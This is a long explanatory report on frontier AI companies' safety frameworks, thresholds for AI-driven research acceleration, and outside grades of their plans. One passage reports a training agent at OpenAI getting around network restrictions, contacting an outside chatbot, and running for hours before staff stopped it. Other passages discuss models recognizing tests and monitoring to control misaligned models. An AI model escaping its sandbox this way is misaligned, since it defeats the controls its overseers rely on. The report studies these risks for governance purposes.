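# Shared Safety Planning Among Frontier AI Companies for a Major Capability Jump

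## What a shared safety plan would have to contain

A shared safety plan is an advance agreement among several AI developers about what they will do together if AI quickly becomes much more capable. No such plan existed in December 2026, although the companies had their own safety policies, some had signed partial agreements with one another, and OpenAI had halted some of its own training that year.

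The parties to such a plan would be the frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The clearest examples are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Much public discussion of their plans centers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The companies define AGI differently, so it is a poor basis for a contract. Two firms could promise to slow down "at AGI" and then disagree in good faith for a year about whether they had reached it.

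A capability jump is a large rise in what AI can do that happens faster than people can test it and build safeguards. Its speed relative to that work matters more than its size. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, and that the slow step in defending software became patching vulnerabilities instead of finding them.

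People usually worry that a jump could come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. (Anthropic reserves the term for the end point, where a system designs its successor with no human help, and writes that "we are not there yet".) A better model writes code and runs experiments faster, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the work again. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own systems, up from low single digits before February 2025. When asked to make the same small training program run faster, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

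It is unclear whether AI is starting to improve itself. Anthropic concedes that its code counts overstate the productivity gain and that human review of the code has become a new bottleneck. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician interviewed for Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, thinks the code figures show a helpful tool rather than a great leap. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which estimated that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research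 intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It added that this did not mean it should necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement.

### The six parts

An agreement among AI companies needs six parts: a trigger, a decision-maker, an action for each company, a way to check compliance, a penalty for breach and a condition for ending the agreement. Farms that share a river would need the same parts if they agreed in a wet year on what to do in a drought, but most of the parts are harder to write for AI companies.

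The trigger is the event that puts the agreement into effect. For the farms, it is the river falling below a painted mark on a post, which anyone can walk down and read. AI capability has no equivalent mark. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of it has equal units like degrees Celsius, so there is no agreed way to say how big a leap a model is. The drafters would have to use something narrower, such as a score on a named test or the share of a company's research that AI carries out. These are only proxies for what people fear, so a company under pressure can always dispute them.

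A shared plan would also have to name who decides that its trigger has been reached. The companies should choose that decision-maker in advance, because once the trigger is close, each of them will have a reason to misread the evidence. The leading company would gain by denying that the trigger had been reached, and the companies behind it would gain by insisting that it had. These conflicts of interest are a reason to give the decision to an outside panel or a public agency, though an outsider will know less than the companies do about what their newest models can do.

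The action is what each party does next, and it must be specific enough to follow. A water-saving plan, for example, should tell farms to cut pumping by a third, or by a fifth for orchards, rather than just to use less water. For AI, the choices include stopping the largest training runs, keeping a new model away from the company's own researchers, moving computing power to safety work, or pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The choice also affects who benefits, since the leader keeps its lead if everyone freezes where they stand, but followers catch up while the leader waits if everyone accepts a common ceiling.

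Monitoring is where the AI case is weakest. Farmers can meter their pumps and let their neighbours read the meters, but Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that they use general-purpose equipment, and that anyone who secretly continued while the others paused could gain the lead. Inspection is also difficult, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic gave METR's reviewers wide access but kept the right to redact, and it removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because, it explained, the material could speed up other AI developers. In a shared plan, those developers are the ones who need reassurance, so they would have to trust an inspector's conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

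The plan also needs a penalty for cheating, just as a farm that pumps at night loses part of its water allocation the next season. Anthropic says a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. It also asks for verification but does not mention a penalty. The company expects that it would slow down if others at the frontier verifiably did the same, which implies one sanction: if a rival cheats, everyone resumes development. That threat may deter a rival that values the pause, but it does little to deter one that never wanted it, and carrying it out ends the protection the agreement was meant to provide.

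Finally, the farms need to know when they can pump freely again, such as after the river has stood above the mark for two weeks. Without such a condition, a company asked to stop has to consider that the stop may be permanent, and will probably refuse. An AI agreement could end on a fixed date, which everyone can verify, but the danger may not have passed by then. It could instead end when developers pass a specified safety test. That would tie the end of the agreement to the danger itself, but the parties would need a test they trust, which again raises the question of who decides.

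### Why speed matters

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) urged frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce racing, comparing this to how building codes and fire standards were developed. The comparison is fair for the content of the rules but less so for the time available to write them, because AI can change much more than buildings usually do while a code is being drafted.

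The most widely used measure of AI's pace is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each one takes. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works alone, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. Such a model also cannot do everything a person does in two hours, since the test tasks are self-contained and have clear right answers,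 and the human comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. It found that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, which is about three and a half working days, not the full working week that some press accounts reported. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes, according to Anthropic's summary of METR's earlier measurements.

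Suppose the frontier developers began negotiating a shared plan at that point and took nine months, which would be quick for rival companies in several countries. If the trend held, horizons would grow by a factor of 2 to the power 9/3.6, or about 5.7, from 27 hours to roughly 153, close to four working weeks. The last column of the table shows the result for the same talks if horizons doubled every seven months, the slower rate that Anthropic gives as the earlier trend.

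| Length of talks | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Horizon at signing | Horizon at signing, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours | 36 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours | 49 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 153 hours | 66 hours |
| 12 months | 10.1 times | 272 hours | 89 hours |

If the negotiators agreed on day one that a time horizon of 100 hours would trigger the plan, models would pass that mark after a little under seven months, about two months before anyone signed. METR also needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a single model, and on trend the horizon grows by about 9% in two weeks.

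### How far to trust the trend

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. An error of that size would put the nine-month growth factor between 4.8 and 6.9. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is quite possible because few people have been timed on the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times in the November set are mostly estimates too.

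Forecasters who know the data well have struggled to predict time horizons. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). November's 27 hours is close to the original guess, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

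A bigger doubt is whether the trend applies to work outside the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models by trial and error. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and the results were much weaker. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). At OpenAI, agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). That would imply a time horizon of a few hours at most, perhaps a tenth of METR's figure.

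Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times longer than those OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If he is right about the growth, a 5.7-fold rise in nine months is too high for everyday research. However, he reconstructed his METR figures from a different index, and staff may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold the internal figures down.

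The curve could also flatten if a shortage of chips or electricity, or some missing idea, slows progress, though Anthropic considers this unlikely. It could also steepen if AI takes over more of the research. The 5.7 is therefore a reason to start negotiating early, but a poor guide to what models will be able to do on a given date.

### A sudden jump, or growth that outruns institutions

AI progress so far looks more like a faster climb than the single, startlingly better model that people often picture when they worry about a capability jump. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw no very large jumps in 2025, even though companies had greatly scaled up training. He did see horizons doubling faster, about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. METR's figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days.

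Over a few months, a jump is hard to distinguish from steady growth. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. If the horizon had doubled steadily every four months, it would have reached a little under eight hours, which is within the newer model's 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A company could therefore have used these results either to claim a jump or to deny one.

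A plan is worth having whether capabilities jump or grow fast and steadily. After a true jump there is no time to negotiate, so companies need to have agreed on the trigger and the actions beforehand. Fast steady growth leaves time to talk but no obvious moment to act. Each model is only somewhat better than the one before, so every company can reasonably say that this release is not the dangerous one, and a year later horizons are ten times longer. In that case the plan is useful mainly because it sets a threshold for action, which the companies would have to agree on before any of them had a model close to it.

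## What each company has promised to do on its own

Several frontier developers have already set thresholds for themselves in published safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. Much of a framework consists of unilateral commitments, meaning promises that a company makes whatever its rivals do. If the companies ever wrote a shared plan, they would probably start from these frameworks, so it matters how far they agree and whether any of them would require a company to stop.

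### How a safety framework works

The British government described the basic design in its 2023 paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. A company should set its risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards are not in place.

The company first names a capability that could cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level at which it must strengthen its safeguards or decide whether to stop. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, a model reaches the lower of two weapons thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

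Next the company tests its models. Testers have to work hard to bring out what a model can do, because a model that fails a careless test may still succeed for a determined user. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this effort, known as elicitation, among the features that many frameworks share. Anthropic (2026) records that some of the company's early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model answer several times and keeping the best answer, though the company thought the effect on safety was minimal. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model had crossed the threshold for AI research, and the assessment was more subjective than the company would have liked.

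If a model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some prevent misuse, such as classifiers (smaller AI models that detect and block dangerous requests). Others protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy.

The last step is deciding whether to continue. METR lists a commitment to halt development among the common elements, to be used if a dangerous capability arrives before the safeguards are ready. This step matters most in a capability jump, and the companies' promises differ most on it.

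### Safety cases

The early frameworks tied each threshold to a list of safeguards. Anthropic has found such lists too rigid for capabilities that do not exist yet, and now asks how a developer could argue that its system is safe. The formal version of such an argument is called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what such an argument looks like. The part on misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) makes eight main claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely. It then argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if some of these claims turned out to be wrong.

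The layers protect against a mistake in any one claim, but they can fail together. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would make the evidence about both covert capabilities and alignment weaker than it looks. Another is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A safety case for today's model is therefore least reliable during a capability jump, when a company would most want to rely on it.

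OpenAI is at an earlier stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. At the time, it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI wrote these guidelines for itself, and they do not yet specify how strong an argument must be before training may continue.

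### Anthropic

On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July, as current. The policy's threshold for automated AI research is met if an Anthropic model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include AI doing the research.

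"Dramatically" here means that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, which compounds. If a company's computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined effect is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, since twice the input to research may yield less than twice the progress.

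Anthropic also compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. In July the company added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but a shortage of something else kept the overall pace level or falling. It reasons that the trend might then continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This is sensible as far as speed goes, but under those conditions AI could be doing most of the company's research, and people could lose track of how it works, without the threshold ever being met.

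Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically and to become better than its paid outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards. It will report on all this and have at least one outside expert review the reports. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole do far more, such as make a strong argument that even a malicious chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, but it says it cannot commit to meeting those recommendations alone.

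The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing directors. The decision needs explicit approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

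Under the approach it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In other cases it would "strongly consider pausing", but its policy does not require it to stop simply because a model is dangerous.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

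The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, defines High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

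If AI tripled the pace of progress at both companies, Anthropic would be well past its threshold, while OpenAI would still be short of the fivefold speedup it classifies as Critical. They would reach different conclusions without either breaking its own rules. They also measure from different starting points, so a shared trigger would require them to agree on a baseline as well as the size of the speedup.

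The same version of OpenAI's framework has the most direct stopping rule of any company's. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. But the company writes that standard itself, so it also decides when the halt ends. OpenAI had reason to consider a halt in 2026, though over hacking rather than AI research. On August 7 it determined that Astra, a model in development, might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools. It confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* on September 1. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the safeguards it built between those dates, while it paused some of its training, and concludes that the company needs a broader approach than the current framework. According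 to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023.

OpenAI is deliberately working toward its own threshold for AI research, since it aims to build an automated researcher. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* pairs that goal with finding ways to keep people involved in the self-improvement loop.

### Reviews and halt orders at OpenAI

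In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a more practical account of how it controls models before release. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and use by the public, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence for safety is insufficient, according to a detailed report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

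During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without a connection to the internet. Once staff start using a model in their own work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. This stage, between training and release, matters most for recursive self-improvement, and a framework that only controlled public release would not cover it, even though a model can help build its successor long before any customer sees it.

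OpenAI has also made it much easier to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt does not depend on code written by individual researchers, and output also stops if the system itself fails. In September, before this system was in place, an agent in training got around the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run failed to stop automatically, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

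A month earlier, OpenAI had introduced a rule for responding to monitoring alerts. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The September run continued for about five times that long, though it is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the rule covered that alert.

The 30-minute rule is still a better model for a shared plan than most of what the frameworks contain, because it makes stopping the default unless staff can show by a deadline that the model is not dangerous. But the rule covers only a single suspicious job. No company has a similar rule for its whole research program that would pause development if nobody could show in time that a jump in capability was safe.

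### Google DeepMind

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, sets two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the first when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at a roughly comparable cost. When a model reaches a threshold, internal governance bodies decide how to respond, and they must accept a safety case before the company releases it. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach the AI research thresholds. Like OpenAI's review before staff use, this covers models used inside the company.

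The first version of Google DeepMind's policy, from 2024, called for the company to pause deployment or development, or add other protections, if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready. The 2025 version focuses on approving deployments and does not clearly require the company to stop training.

Google DeepMind has also published a plan for the technical work behind such safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, April 2025) divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, honest mistakes by AI, and structural harms that arise from many actors with no one clearly at fault. The plan addresses the first two. To prevent misuse, it proposes identifying dangerous capabilities early and using security, restricted access and monitoring to keep them from people who would abuse them.

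They propose two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to train a model that has the right goals. Since people will struggle to judge the work of a system more capable than they are, other AI systems would help them, for example by arguing against each other so that a human judge can see the flaws in each answer. The second is to assume that this training has failed, so the company would limit the model's access and check its actions, as it would with an employee it does not trust. Research into how models work internally would support both.

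The plan assumes that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly, without large sudden leaps, as computing power and research effort increase, so that researchers can test safeguards on each generation before the next. But the paper also says that AI could speed up AI research, in which case progress that is smooth relative to effort could still be very fast in calendar time. It concludes that safety work has to speed up too, partly with AI's help, but does not settle whether it would keep up.

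Google DeepMind has since turned some of the paper's ideas into policy. The September 2025 framework includes levels for models that might reason their way around human control, and safety reviews of internal deployments bring the paper's ideas into the company's decisions. The paper is still useful as a research agenda, but it contains no schedule or point at which the company would stop, and it does not cover coordination with competitors.

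### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but sets no threshold for AI research. If a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes it describes and Meta cannot reduce the risk, senior leaders are to stop development.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, relied more on numerical targets in its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). For example, it aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects, and to lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty. Outsiders can check such targets more easily than arguments, but these measure how a model behaves, so they would not show that it had become much more capable. The framework has no threshold for automated AI research. It allows xAI to shut down a system temporarily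 in an emergency but does not require it to do so.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, had not published comparable frameworks by late 2025. The most detailed Chinese document came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy, in July 2025. Its proposed thresholds included loss of control over AI that improves itself. Companies may adopt the proposal, but it does not bind them.

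### The frameworks and the six parts of a plan

The table sets the frameworks against the six parts of a shared plan. The trigger column covers AI research only.

| Company and version | Trigger | Who decides | Action | Outside check | Penalty | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI doubles the pace of progress, or could replace its researchers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Security, logging, alignment tests and public reports | Expert review of risk reports | None | No general condition |
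| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical: a superhuman researcher, or a fivefold speedup | Leadership, with internal advice | At Critical, halt until safeguards meet a standard | Outside tests of the most capable models | None | When OpenAI has set the standard |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI substantially speeds up progress, or automates a research team | Internal governance bodies | Safety case before release or large internal use | None binding | None | When the internal body accepts the case |
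| Meta, February 2025 | None | Senior leaders | Stop if a critical risk remains | None binding | None | When Meta has reduced the risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | None | Company staff | Safeguards, possibly a temporary shutdown | None binding | None | No fixed condition |

In every row, the company itself decides whether it has crossed its threshold. That is normal for an internal policy, but it means the companies could not produce a shared plan just by combining their frameworks.

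California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act supplies some of the missing penalties. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic and OpenAI address such requirements in documents separate from their voluntary commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might evade oversight. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers the company's wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A company might therefore break one of its more ambitious promises without violating the document it wrote for regulators.

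### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

Anthropic and METR have both assessed whether Anthropic's models have crossed the company's threshold for AI research. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

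On November 10 Anthropic said in a document for investors that it had determined it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. This is a strength of the policy, since benchmark scores show a speedup only after the research behind it has happened, and a company that waited for them would act late. But it also means that outsiders cannot check the decision. Anthropic has not named the future models it has in mind or said how much acceleration it expects, and its forecasts are among the material it had METR leave out.

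The planned measures are the clearest consequence, and Anthropic had already completed one of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October, the company's automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards had met the goal of matching or beating the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of the rest of the determination.

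It is much less clear whether Anthropic must slow down. Its two promises to delay apply to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic has now concluded that the threshold is met, but it has not said that any particular model meets it. Whether the promises apply depends on how soon such a model will exist and on what Anthropic's rivals have, and Anthropic judges both.

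Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by six weeks, to January, and asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve their successors. There is no public evidence that the threshold caused the delay. The policy sets no deadline for Anthropic to decide what the threshold means for its training plans. The company's next *Risk Report* is due by February 2027. If METR's trend holds, time horizons would by then be almost twice as long as when Anthropic made its determination.

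## How outside reviewers have graded the companies' plans

Each company judges whether it has kept to its own framework, so anyone comparing the plans has to rely on outside graders. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a scorecard published about twice a year. In the latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies. None scored above a C+ overall. The highest grade for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI at or above human level, was a D+.

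### How the grading works

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It selected Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and three Chinese companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai). It chose them mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard in April 2026, but it also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

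Staff at the institute collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). Most of the evidence came from company policies, test reports, research papers and news coverage. The institute also sent each company 35 questions about things companies seldom disclose, such as how they treat whistleblowers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the previous survey.

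The reviewers, experts in machine learning or AI governance, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2025 | Existential safety, December 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
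|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | F | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D- | D | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | F | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | Not graded | F | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | Not graded | F |

### What the reviewers credited and what they found missing

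Only one of the four existential safety indicators, the one on company strategy, is directly about a plan. For this indicator, the institute looks for a technical agenda that is very likely to keep superhuman AI under control, a way to detect models with the wrong goals, and clear criteria for halting development. It also looks for an explanation of how the company would stop insiders from using superhuman AI to seize political power. The other three indicators cover the monitoring of models used inside the company, published safety research, and support for outside researchers.

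The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit safety strategy, and that they earned higher grades than the rest only because they had done more research and given more support to outsiders. The institute counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Meta had nine, Alibaba Cloud had four and the other four companies had none.

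The reviewers praised some things, including Anthropic's classifiers, Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, and OpenAI's call for international institutions that could slow development when necessary. They also welcomed Meta's decision to start treating loss of control as a risk. But one reviewer called Anthropic's approach "sensible but entirely inadequate", and several thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing toward recursive self-improvement.

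One reviewer also objected to the companies' reliance on interpretability (research into how models work internally) because detecting a problem does not prevent it. This is a good argument against relying on detection alone. But a company that could not detect dangerous goals or abilities would not know when to stop, so better detection would make any shared plan easier to write.

The institute's survey asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. OpenAI and Meta said they had published theirs. OpenAI cited a statement of its safety principles, and Meta cited its safety framework. Anthropic and Z.ai said they each had an internal plan. Z.ai said it had not published its plan because the field was changing quickly and the solutions were still uncertain. Google DeepMind's published responses contain no answer to this question.

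The companies and the reviewers seem to disagree about what counts as a plan. OpenAI's principles, which include keeping people in control and using several layers of defense, describe how the company intends to approach the problem. The institute wanted evidence that the approach would work and a point at which the company would stop if it did not.

The companies did better on their safety frameworks, where Anthropic earned a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The reviewers wanted more measurable thresholds and clearer authority to enforce them. They objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisers, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. They also thought companies had undermined the frameworks by weakening earlier promises to pause.

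For two companies, the reviewers graded newer documents than the 2025 versions described above. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026. Meta replaced its framework the same month, and the new version calls for development with mitigations at the most dangerous level, where the old one required the company to stop.

The testing gaps matter more for a capability jump. Almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished only after many of its own staff were already using the model, and internal use is the stage that matters most for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's November rule on reviews before staff use addresses part of this problem but came too late for the reviewers to consider.

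### Changes over three editions

The existential safety grades have risen slightly since 2025. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), six reviewers graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic got a D for existential safety, Google DeepMind got a D-, and the other five, including OpenAI, failed. One reviewer found that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan". By December the institute had added Alibaba Cloud, two indicators and two reviewers, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all received a D. In July 2026 it added Mistral and indicators on safety incidents and military use. By then two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined.

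The four existential safety indicators stayed the same throughout, so these grades are easier to compare over time than the overall ones. OpenAI's rise from an F to a D+ probably reflects some real improvements. For instance, it had begun using an AI system to monitor its internal coding agents, and in February 2026 it committed $7.5 million to independent alignment research.

Smaller changes are hard to interpret. If one of six reviewers raises a company's grade in an area from a D to a C, the average rises by 0.17 points, more than half the distance between a D and a D+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company improved or the panel changed. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between December and July because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the cutoff.

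Anthropic's existential safety grade rose from D to D+ during the same months that it weakened its pledge to pause. The reviewers strongly criticized that decision, so the higher grade suggests that a company can gain more credit for research and monitoring than it loses for weakening such a pledge. For readers who mainly want to know whether a company would pause, the reviewers' comments are more useful than the grade.

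### How far to trust the grades

The institute advocates restrictions on AI development, so it is not a neutral observer. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in frontier development, according to Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds*. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It also promotes a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until the technology is controllable and has public support. Z.ai's chief executive signed that statement, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

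One of the Index's ten information sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed the superintelligence statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Neither counts toward the existential safety grade, but both could affect the overall grade.

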